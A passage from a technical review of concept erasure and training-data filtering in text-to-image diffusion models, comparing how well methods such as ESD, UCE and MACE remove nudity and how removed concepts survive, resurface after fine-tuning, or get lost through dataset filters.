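| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.0% |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −7.8% | −12.1% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% |
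| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |

MACE kept "person" almost intact in Kim and colleagues' test but did badly here. Asking only for a portrait is an easy test, and a model that passes it can still fail on longer descriptions of people.

Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and keeping these abilities. The methods at the bottom of the table fit this description, but others don't. ACE removed nearly all the nudity without reducing the average score for combining things, and MACE removed less than ACE but did more damage. Much of the loss therefore depends on the method. However, even ACE's score for arranging objects left, right, above or below one another fell by 31%.

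Scores for positioning objects fell most overall, with a median loss of 31%, compared with 15% for colours and a 6% gain for shapes. The medians are more informative than the averages here because a few methods, including SalUn and EraseDiff, severely damaged almost every ability. On GenEval, the original model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of pictures, so changes in its position score mean little.

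These losses are surprising because bananas and dogs have little in common with nudity, and unrelated concepts mostly survived in the experiments on object removal. But Wang and colleagues had asked for only one thing at a time, and single objects mostly survived the removal of nudity too. After ESD, the model drew a single requested object 90% of the time, down from 93%, but its success with two objects fell from 35% to 24%. Koma and colleagues suggest that different concepts share the same cross-attention layers, so an edit aimed at nudity can also disturb how the model combines other things.

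The pictures failed in several ways. AdvUnlearn often left out the first object in a prompt. SalUn repeated backgrounds such as brick walls, and EraseDiff put a generic figure in the middle regardless of the prompt. FID did not reflect some of this damage. AdvUnlearn's FID was 18.5, close to the original model's 17.9, although its score for colours had fallen by half.

### How many internal features to steer

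If a model stored nudity in one place, it might be possible to remove it without touching anything else. Cassano and colleagues looked for such a place with SAEmnesia, their sparse autoencoder trained to assign each concept to a single feature. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the full I2P set:

| Method | Features steered | Detections | Without armpits, bellies and feet |
|---|---|---|---|
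| Original model | none | 743 | 362 |
| SAEmnesia | 1 | 47 | 18 |
| SAEmnesia | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| SAeUron | 205 | 18 | 8 |

Steering one feature removed most of the nudity, and steering two left fewer detections than SAeUron did by steering 205. Cassano and colleagues used two because they had trained the autoencoder on only two prompts about nudity, one for a man and one for a woman. They suspect that the concept was harder to capture in one feature because the training data contained so little nudity.

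Cassano and colleagues multiplied feature activity by −49 when they targeted one feature and by −600 when they targeted two, so some or all of the improvement could come from the stronger intervention rather than from the second feature. They report exactly the same image quality scores for both settings and did not check whether the model still drew people, so the side effects of the stronger intervention are unknown.

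The number of features doesn't measure how widely the image model spreads the concept. SAeUron needs 205 features for nudity and SAEmnesia needs only two, although both describe activations from the same model, because researchers trained the autoencoders differently. A feature that SAEmnesia assigns to nudity may still combine skin, poses and body shapes, in which case steering it would change those too.

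### New starting noise, same prompt

Most tests generate one picture per prompt from a fixed starting noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* shows that this can make prompts look safer than they are. Koma and colleagues took 200 prompts for nudity and excluded those that still produced it with the benchmark's fixed noise. They then ran the remaining prompts with 20 other random noises, without altering the prompts or searching for noises likely to produce nudity.

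Nudity returned in only 1% of these pictures with SalUn, though this is the method that produced brick walls instead. The rate was 4% with ACE, 7% with ESD, 12% with Receler, 22% with MACE, 25% with both EAP and UCE, and 31% with SAFREE. Forget-Me-Not had the highest rate, 55%, but it had removed little in the first place.

A single noise can still give a good estimate of the average rate of nudity. With ESD, 14.0% of pictures were nude with the fixed noise and 12.8% with the 20 others. But a single noise can't show that a particular prompt is safe. If every apparently safe prompt had a 7% chance of producing nudity each time, about 77% of them would do so at least once in 20 attempts. The real share is probably lower, because some prompts are riskier than others, but the risk still matters because users often generate many pictures from one prompt.

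The problem begins during removal. Training usually draws its starting noises at random, and once the model has partly forgotten nudity, few of them still produce it. Most training steps then go to cases that are already safe. Koma and colleagues propose to generate pictures from 20 noises at each step and train only on the four in which a classifier sees the most nudity. With $A_i$ for the classifier's confidence in picture $i$, the weight of that picture in the loss is

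$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j + \gamma},$$

where $N$ is 20 and the small constant $\gamma$ prevents division by zero when hardly any nudity is left. NudeNet guided the training, and Open-NSFW2 judged the results. Among 4,000 pictures, the number with nudity fell from 510 to 201 for ESD and from 491 to 60 for ACE. Human judges saw an even larger improvement for ESD, from 24% of pictures to under 3%, but a smaller one for Receler, from 33% to 22%. Training ESD took about seven and a half hours instead of four and a half.

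The improvement generally did not harm related concepts. Koma and colleagues measured how well pictures matched prompts with the nudity taken out. This score rose slightly for ESD, ACE and Receler and fell slightly for EAP.

### Newer and faster models

Nearly all the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Koma and colleagues also tested starting noises on three later models, using 4,000 pictures and Open-NSFW2 each time:

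| Model | Original | After removal | With their sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.2% | 12.8% (ESD) | 5.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 58.9% | 16.8% (ESD) | 6.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | not reported | 31.1% (DUO) | 23.5% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 38.9% | 25.1% (EraseAnything) | 17.6% |

DUO trains on pairs of pictures with and without the target, and EraseAnything is a method for newer models such as FLUX. FLUX produced less nudity than Stable Diffusion 1.4 to begin with, but removal eliminated only about a third of it, compared with 85% for ESD on the older model. The methods differ, so the gap may not be due to the models. Koma and colleagues did not repeat their tests of positions and colours on these models.

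Some models, trained to imitate a slower one, produce a picture in a few steps instead of about 50. They determine the picture early, which leaves removal methods designed for many steps less opportunity to change it. Patel and colleagues tested removal on two of these models, DreamShaper-V8-LCM and SD-Turbo, with the I2P prompts. ESD-x reduced NudeNet's detections from 744 to 156 on DreamShaper but only from 308 to 235 on SD-Turbo. Concept ablation reduced them to 37 and 195, respectively.

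Patel and colleagues' own method, CePU, trains the model to favour the harmless picture in each pair. It compares how consistently the model predicts the same final picture from neighbouring steps, rather than comparing errors in the predicted noise. It left 4 nudity detections on DreamShaper and 3 on SD-Turbo. On harmless prompts, it also changed DreamShaper's pictures much less than ESD-u did, with a perceptual distance from the originals of 0.08 compared with 0.27. They averaged this distance over general prompts and did not separately measure how well the models still drew people.

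## Whether a removed concept is gone or only hidden

A model that no longer draws nudes when prompted may have lost the ability, or it may still have it. Its pictures can look the same in both cases. The difference appears later, when someone uses the model in an unusual way or trains it on new pictures. The difference also matters for neighbouring concepts, because the edits that remove a target most deeply tend to damage those concepts the most.

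### Two ways to stop drawing something

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways concept erasure can work. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the prompt steers the image. Destruction-based removal makes images of the target concept less likely whatever the prompt.

Bayes' rule shows the difference. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

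$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x) .$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that the model draws picture $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ measures how strongly the picture is linked to prompt $c$. Avoidance weakens the link between pictures of horses and the word "horse", so a prompt about a jockey may still produce a horse. Destruction lowers $P(x)$ for every picture of a horse, so horses become rarer under all prompts.

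Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a string of random letters. So if an edited model responds to "dog" with a landscape, we can't tell from the picture whether it has lost its knowledge of what dogs look like or only the meaning of the word.

### Tests for what remains

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to remove ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on pictures of the target. Another, Task Vector, trains the model to draw the target more often and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

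They tested the edited models in several ways. They searched for inputs that still produced the target, gave the model part of a picture to complete, had the original model begin a picture for the edited one to finish, and added extra randomness during generation. The final version of the paper adds a test in which a classifier steers the picture towards the target. These are some of the results for objects, as the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested object:

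| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Extra randomness | Original model begins | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
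| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

All seven methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. In the other tests, UCE and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance, while gradient ascent comes closest to destruction. Task Vector and STEREO are harder to classify. Task Vector withstood the input search, but its model restored a recognizable *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting. STEREO's model drew the target in 21.2% of pictures that the original model had begun. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

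The three methods that best resisted the input search also did worst on the other twelve concepts in the experiment. Those concepts are as different as a church and a chainsaw, so the loss may be larger for concepts closely related to the removed one.

Another test tracks what the model draws in place of the target concept as the edit gets stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures often settled on one alternative concept near the target, while those from ESD were more varied and resembled pictures made without a prompt. This fits the two mechanisms, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

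Some tests are less informative than they look. To test the effect of extra randomness, Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one CLIP rated closest to the target. A model that draws the target in 1% of its pictures has a 21% chance of drawing it at least once in 24 independent attempts. Much of ESD-u's rise from 1.0% to 27.7% could therefore come from the additional attempts.

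In the picture-completion test, the classifier recognized the object in 62% to 69% of pictures, depending on the method, compared with 78% for the original model. But the missing square covered only a fifth of the picture, so the classifier could often identify a church from the part the edited model hadn't drawn.

A test can also supply the information it is meant to detect. When the original model begins the picture, it sets the layout and large shapes, which are part of what makes a picture recognizable as a church. Recovering the target therefore shows that something remained in the edited model only if the test didn't provide what was recovered. Failing to recover the target doesn't show that it is gone, because a different test might still find it.

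### Looking inside the model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, test the activations more directly. Like SAeUron, they use sparse autoencoders, here to compare a model before and after a concept is removed. They identify features that distinguish, for example, cats from dogs less well after the edit than before. They then restore these features' original responses while the edited model generates pictures of new scenes. As a control, they apply the same numerical changes to randomly chosen features.

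The tests covered six methods and thirteen concepts, mostly in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A detector found nudity in 48% to 77% of pictures across the five methods tested for it, compared with at most 6% for the random features. Cats returned in 10% of pictures after ESD-u and in 62% to 81% after the other five methods. Monet's style never returned. Most other styles and copyrighted characters returned only occasionally, but Georges Seurat's style returned in at least 55% of pictures for each of the five methods tested on it.

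These figures are probably somewhat high, because Shi and colleagues chose the layers in two ways and report the stronger result for each case, and because some of the recovered pictures contained only a texture or a body part. The low figures for styles may be partly due to the detector, which recognized Monet in only 47% of the original model's pictures.

The random control shows that the result depends on which features change. It doesn't show that the edited model still contained the concept, because the restored values come from the original model and carry information about the target. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model might build the target from this information. They also say that a negative result applies only to the direction and strength they tested, so the edited model may still contain Monet's style.

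Work on other kinds of models confirms that a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it still holds internally. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that, in image classifiers, a simple linear classifier trained on the hidden features after unlearning can recover nearly the original accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model can keep any amount of information about a sensitive topic in its hidden state while revealing none of it in its output.

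Their proof relies on the last layer, which turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next word. If moving the hidden state in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so information stored in that direction never reaches the output. Their experiments recovered supposedly forgotten answers from intermediate layers. The theorem doesn't cover image models, but an edit that only weakens a word's influence would similarly hide a concept without removing it.

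### What ordinary further training brings back

Users often fine-tune a published model to teach it a new style or subject. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) found that this can bring back a removed concept, even when the new pictures are harmless and don't show that concept.

They removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, including two more that fine-tune the model, SDD and SHS. They then trained each model on a small set of other pictures. After removing 100 celebrities, for example, they used pictures of ten celebrities who weren't among them. After removing cars, ships and birds, they used subjects such as trout, roses and lobsters. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the removed content before and after this training:

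| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Hate, violence, self-harm and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
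| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

EraseDiff removed the objects almost perfectly at first, but they returned almost completely. The objects hardly returned after UCE or MACE, and UCE was by far the most stable method for celebrities. But UCE had removed little of the harmful content to begin with. The character Iron Man returned less often, in at most 37% of pictures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD and UCE gave similar results for celebrities.

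Sometimes a removed object reappeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in place of an airplane. This happened on less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for each method.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, took more care to keep the target out of the new pictures. They generated them with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3, and used a classifier to discard any that showed the target. They then trained each edited model on ten concepts in turn, starting with the closest. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. A classifier found the removed concept in these shares of pictures before and after training on all ten:

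| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 18% → 100% | 8% → 44% | 24% → 73% |
| SalUn | 0% → 46% | not reported | 15% → 70% | not reported |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | 28% → 49% | not reported | 16% → 70% |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 0% → 5% | 31% → 53% | not reported |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 22% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 61% |

Nudity returned much more often than golf balls after removal with MACE and Receler, yet *The Illusion of Unlearning* counts both methods as robust for nudity. The paper counts a concept as revived only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of pictures and the pictures match their prompts almost as well as the original model's. MACE and Receler passed because their pictures matched the prompts less well. A developer who wants no nudity would still consider both methods failures, since nudity appeared in 70% and 61% of their pictures.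 The test used only 20 prompts with five pictures each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases are too large to be chance.

UCE's stability depends on how researchers run it. George and colleagues found that it removed golf balls and mostly kept them out, but left Van Gogh's style in 31% of pictures. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) found almost the reverse. In their tests, UCE left golf balls in 80% of pictures, while Van Gogh's style stayed below 25% even after further training.

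People who deliberately try to restore a removed concept can often do so too, as Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, investigate.

### Why removed concepts return

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two causes. One is overlap between the removed concept and the changes needed to fit the new pictures. The other is low curvature, meaning the loss barely changes as the weights move in certain directions, so even a weak training signal can move them far.

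They derive both from a simplified diffusion model that predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix $W$. The removed concept is a set of directions, and $P_C$ extracts the part of a matrix that lies in them. Perfect removal means $P_C W = 0$. Their lower limit on the change during further training is inversely proportional to

$$\bar\alpha_t\,\lambda + (1-\bar\alpha_t) ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the new pictures in the removed directions and $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 when little noise remains. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces this expression from 1 to 0.19, so the limit becomes about five times as high.

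However, overlap turns out to be unnecessary in this model. If $P_C W = 0$, the gradient of the loss $L$ in the removed directions is exactly

$$P_C \nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C ,$$

which doesn't depend on the new pictures at all. It arises because noise covers every direction, so the model has to learn to predict it in the removed directions too. If the new pictures contain nothing in those directions, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and subtract it. This would keep the concept out of its pictures. The derivation therefore shows that the weights change, but not that the concept returns.

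The simplified model also starts with no trace of the concept, whereas a real network may still store it in weights that the edit didn't change. Aladawi and colleagues use this possibility to explain why the two versions of ESD differ. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which breaks the link between the word and the picture but leaves the visual knowledge in other layers, so further training only has to repair that link. ESD-u changes the other layers, which ordinary fine-tuning also changes, so training can reverse the edit directly.

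In their tests, golf balls returned sooner after ESD-u than after ESD-x, and Van Gogh's style returned only after ESD-u. But Suriyakumar and colleagues found that UCE, which like ESD-x edits only cross-attention, stayed stable even when they trained all the weights or just the cross-attention layers. They suspect this is because UCE calculates its new weights directly. So the location of an edit is probably only part of the explanation.

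### Surviving knowledge or quick relearning

When a removed concept returns, the knowledge may have survived the edit, or the model may have learned it again. In the celebrity experiment, models edited with ESD were trained on pictures of ten other people, and then drew the removed celebrities recognizably in 95% of pictures. The training pictures contained no information about what removed celebrities such as Andrew Garfield look like. This is strong evidence that the faces had remained in the model and that the training made them accessible again.

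The return of nudity after MACE is harder to interpret. A model that still draws skin, bodies and statues can combine them into a nude, and training on new pictures of people may make it better at this. The nudity could therefore come from surviving knowledge of nudes, new learning or a recombination of related concepts. Golf balls are an intermediate case, since other balls show the shape but not the dimples.

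A control experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train a second model from scratch in the same way but without the target. They would then give both models the same further training and measure how often each draws the target during that training. If only the edited model draws the target, the knowledge survived. If both learn to draw it equally fast, the training pictures or the remaining concepts are enough to explain the result.

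Suppose the edited model draws horses in half of its pictures after training on 20 pictures of horses, while the twin needs 2,000. The edited model's large head start must come from something it retained. The two models also need to draw related animals, such as donkeys, equally well before this training. Otherwise, the edited model might learn horses more slowly because the edit damaged its ability to draw donkeys, and this could hide any surviving knowledge of horses.

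Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten examples was around 50%. Further training on only the remaining examples raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at about 50% after the same training, so the recovery came from information that unlearning had left in the model.

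The same control would improve the tests inside the model. Researchers could add Shi and colleagues' feature values to a twin that had never learned about cats. Any cats it then drew would come from the added values and the concepts it had learned from other pictures. Researchers could also have a twin finish pictures that the original model had begun.

Training a twin of Stable Diffusion without the removed concept is expensive, but researchers have cheaper options. They can use a small image generator, as Fan and colleagues did when they retrained one without airplanes to evaluate SalUn. They can also use a model trained on filtered data as the twin, if the rest of its training matches. Or they can teach an existing model an invented character, remove it, and compare the result with a copy that never learned it. TOFU, a language-model benchmark, uses fictional authors in a similar way.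 An invented character gives a clear test of whether a removed concept survives, but it may not behave like nudity, which a model learns together with people from the start.

### Attempts to make removal last

Aladawi and colleagues add a hardening step after removal, called Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU). They choose concepts that resemble the target, run them through the edited model, and find the main directions in which each layer's activations vary. If $P$ projects onto these directions, each hardening step changes the gradient for a layer's weights $W$ to

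$$\nabla_W L - (\nabla_W L)\,P .$$

The step can then change the layer's response only in the remaining directions. For ESD, hardening continues the original removal training under this restriction.

The method doesn't guarantee that the removal will survive later fine-tuning, although Aladawi and colleagues write that it does. Its restriction applies only to the hardening steps, and a user who downloads the model can train it in any direction.

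The experiments show a more limited benefit from hardening. Aladawi and colleagues trained the hardened models in ten stages, numbered 0 to 9. After ESD-u, Van Gogh's style returned at stage 6 without hardening. With hardening it didn't return, but the classifier rate reached 28.6%, just below the 30% that counts as a return. Hardening also delayed the return of golf balls after ESD-u from stage 1 to stage 4. After ESD-x, they returned at stage 4 with or without hardening. Where UCE had failed to remove golf balls, hardening didn't help.

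Some of the improvement might come from training with ESD for longer. Running the same number of extra steps without the projection would show how much the projection contributes.

The choice of similar concepts also matters. For golf balls removed with ESD-u, using pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls as the similar concepts delayed the golf balls' return until stage 4, while tennis balls and other sports balls delayed it only until stage 2. Visual similarity helped more than belonging to the same category. For nudity, swimmers and statues might therefore work better than other kinds of adult content, but Aladawi and colleagues tested only golf balls and Van Gogh.

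An alternative, Meta-Unlearning, simulates later training during removal. Aladawi and colleagues say it makes related harmless concepts break down if someone trains the model back towards the target. They report that it takes about two hours, compared with six minutes for PGU, and that each works better for some concepts. They also object that Meta-Unlearning can't distinguish an attempt to restore the target from legitimate training. If the target were nudity, for example, fine-tuning the model on swimwear might leave it unable to draw people properly.

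## Leaving the concept out of the training data

A developer can try to keep nudity out of the training data instead of removing it from a finished model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains that the company filtered the model's training images because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. However, filters make mistakes, and a model may still be able to produce nudity by combining what it learned from the remaining images.

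### What DALL·E 2's filters did to pictures of women

OpenAI trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. People then labelled difficult cases, including harmless images that a classifier had flagged and images similar to those it tended to miss. OpenAI chose a strict threshold because it cared more about catching every bad image than about keeping every good one. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate the company's content policy.

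To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings. One learned from all the images and the other only from those that passed the filters. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, but its other pictures changed too. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

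OpenAI suggests two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. Either would make the filters remove more images of women than of men. The captions fit this explanation, since the word "woman" appeared 14% less often after filtering and "man" only 6% less often.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining images are two thirds cats and one third dogs, so counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

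To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The image's weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} .$$

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so each dog gets a weight of 1.5. Each cat gets 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat. The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every remaining image the same weight, and the imbalance would remain.

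Reweighting brought "woman" and "man" to within 1% of their original frequency. After further training with the new weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples that OpenAI had found.

But reweighting can only use the images that are left. If a filter has removed most pictures of women in swimwear, the extra weight goes to pictures of women in other clothes. The model then trains on the right number of women but still very few in swimwear. OpenAI checked word frequencies and particular prompts, neither of which would reveal such a loss.

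Figure paintings are at similar risk. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes and found that they couldn't reliably distinguish art from pornography from the image alone, even after further training. The classifiers' performance also varied with the style of the work and the gender of the person shown. A developer who cleaned a dataset with such a classifier would remove some of the paintings along with the pornography.

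According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against pictures of women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity, so filtering alone did not remove the ability.

### A study of filtering out children

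Creţu and colleagues tested more directly whether filtering can stop a model from producing child sexual abuse material, by training models from scratch with and without a filter. Leaving out only the illegal images isn't enough, because a model might combine what it has learned separately about children and about adult sexual content. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

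A more drastic option is to leave all pictures of people out of the training data. GLIDE's developers once did this and could not get the resulting model to draw any people. This prevents every harmful picture of a person, but it also prevents the harmless ones that most developers want to keep.

Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 ways to detect children, using images, captions or both. They counted anyone under 18 as a child and included drawings and partial views of a body. The best method found 93.9% of the images with children in a sample from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children.

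The researchers estimate that about 7% of CC3M's images show a child, but the filter removed 27% of the collection, so about three quarters of the images it removed showed no child. It still left roughly 9,800 images of children in CC3M and an estimated 519,000 in LAION-Face, a larger collection of images in which software had found a human face.

They then trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each collection, using the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture. Within each pair, they kept the initial weights, data order and random noise the same as far as possible. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the pictures.

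Filtering made the stand-in harder to generate, but the models could still produce it. The children in their pictures looked seven to eight years older on average than those from the unfiltered models. The experiment can't show whether the filtered models learned from the children that the detector missed or adapted what they knew about adults.

To study the effect of a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used a concept that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have seen, a Pokémon character released after the model. The model couldn't draw the character, even from detailed descriptions. After further training on pictures of the character, the model could draw it, including with glasses. The researchers conclude that current methods for filtering images of children out of training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight models.

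Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for nudity because they change a picture less, and the test covered only images with visible faces. The Pokémon is also an unusually favourable case for a perfect filter, because its design, unlike a nude, is hard to build from other concepts.

### What happened to playgrounds and mothers

An ideal filter would leave every other concept unchanged. A general measure of image quality changed significantly in only two comparisons, which suggested that filtering had mostly achieved this. But Creţu and colleagues also generated 50 pictures from each model for each of the prompts "playground", "woman" and "mother", and found changes that the measure had missed.

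The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the one trained on filtered CC3M was not. Creţu and colleagues suspect this is because every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in a playground usually belong to children. Removing images of children therefore removed most of the images of playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, so the filtered dataset probably still had enough images of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

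Filtering didn't make women harder to draw, and it sometimes made mothers easier to draw, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures of mothers also contained children. But it made the mothers look older with both collections. With LAION-Face, the filtered model also more often drew women and mothers as paintings or in other stylized forms.

Reducing the filter's false alarms did not solve the problem. Creţu and colleagues trained further models with detectors that raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more children. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer significantly more stylized. But with CC3M, the new filter led to fewer playgrounds and more stylized mothers, neither of which the first filter had caused.

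These models come close to the retraining standard, but the way they depict neighbouring concepts still changed. Larger datasets would probably contain enough images of playgrounds for a model to learn to draw them. Creţu and colleagues expect that the model's depictions of related concepts would still change, because the filter removes images of some kinds of mothers more often than others.

### How many missed images are too many

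A filter can miss a few images of a concept and still work if the model can't learn the concept from them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found that small models that drew coloured shapes needed a minimum number of examples to learn a new combination. One model learned to change an object's colour after about 10 examples of a new combination, but needed more to learn to change the shape. They suggest that developers could filter until fewer examples of the unwanted concept remain than the model needs to learn it.

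Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images a real image model needs before it can imitate a particular face or artistic style. They compared different people and artists within already trained models, because they estimated that training many models with different numbers of images of the same person could cost $10 million for a single concept. For each of 400 names in a group, they counted the matching training images and measured how closely the model's pictures resembled them. They then looked for the number of images at which the resemblance suddenly improved.

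Three versions of Stable Diffusion began to imitate a person's face or an artist's style when the training data contained between 200 and 600 images of that person or in that style. The estimate assumes that different faces, or different styles, are about equally hard to learn.

At the 94% detection rate, a filter would miss 180 of 3,000 images of a singer, which may be too few for the model to imitate the singer. But Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 images for Van Gogh. The same filter would miss nearly 13,000 of those, and it would have to detect 99.9% of them to leave only about 200.

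Filtering is therefore more promising for rare concepts than for common ones. The threshold for a concept as varied as nudity may differ from the threshold for a single face, and nobody has measured it. A model can also learn about such a concept from related images, so counting only the images that show it may underestimate what the model can learn.

### Why models can combine concepts they saw separately

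A model that only reproduced its training images would never draw a new combination. Bayes' rule helps explain why diffusion models can. Suppose the training data contain horses and snow but never a horse in snow. If a picture $x$ by itself determines whether each description fits, then for descriptions $a$ and $b$,

$$P(x \mid a, b) \propto P(x)\,P(a \mid x)\,P(b \mid x) .$$

In terms of noise predictions, this becomes

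$$\epsilon(a,b) \approx \epsilon(\varnothing) + \big[\epsilon(a) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big] + \big[\epsilon(b) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big] .$$

The first bracket makes the picture more like a horse and the second makes it more like a snowy scene. The model can learn each from images that show only one of the two. The formula is approximate because noise can hide the details that determine whether a description fits. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) combines a model's predictions for separate concepts in a similar way and, without retraining, produces combinations that were absent from the training data.

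For this to work, the bracket for "horse" also has to be useful in snow scenes, where the model has never used it. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) proposes that this holds when the prediction for each part of the picture depends on only a few pixels and a few parts of the prompt. The prediction for the horse's head then doesn't depend on whether the ground is grass or snow.

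Bradley tested this with models that had to draw more objects than any training image contained. The models that succeeded had this property and those that failed did not. Forcing it on one of the failed models made that model succeed too, which is good evidence that the property is a cause of success.

Training on varied examples also helps a model separate concepts. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models on images of coloured shapes, leaving out some of the pairings. They used about 15,000 images each time but varied the number of colours each shape appeared in. With two colours per shape on average, the models drew about 40% of the missing pairings correctly. With four, they drew between 59% and 100% correctly, and with six or more they drew all of them correctly. Showing the models the same pairings more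 often did not consistently improve the results.

Okawa and colleagues trained an image model on one dataset in which the only small objects were blue triangles. When they asked the model for a small circle, it drew a small triangle, because it had not learned "small" separately from "triangle". Adding more examples later did not fix this.

The ability to combine concepts can appear suddenly because the model must get every concept right at once. An image of a small blue triangle, for example, needs the correct size, colour and shape. If the model gets each property right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% for each property, it succeeds 73% of the time. A modest improvement in each skill can therefore greatly improve the model's ability to combine them, so a test on a small or partly trained model may underestimate what a better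 model can combine.

Models handle new values much worse than new combinations of familiar values. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models also correctly drew circles with radii of up to 24 pixels, but failed at 27 pixels and above. They failed at some new combinations too. When they had to combine shapes with numbers of objects, they drew the right shape only about 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of the possible pairings.

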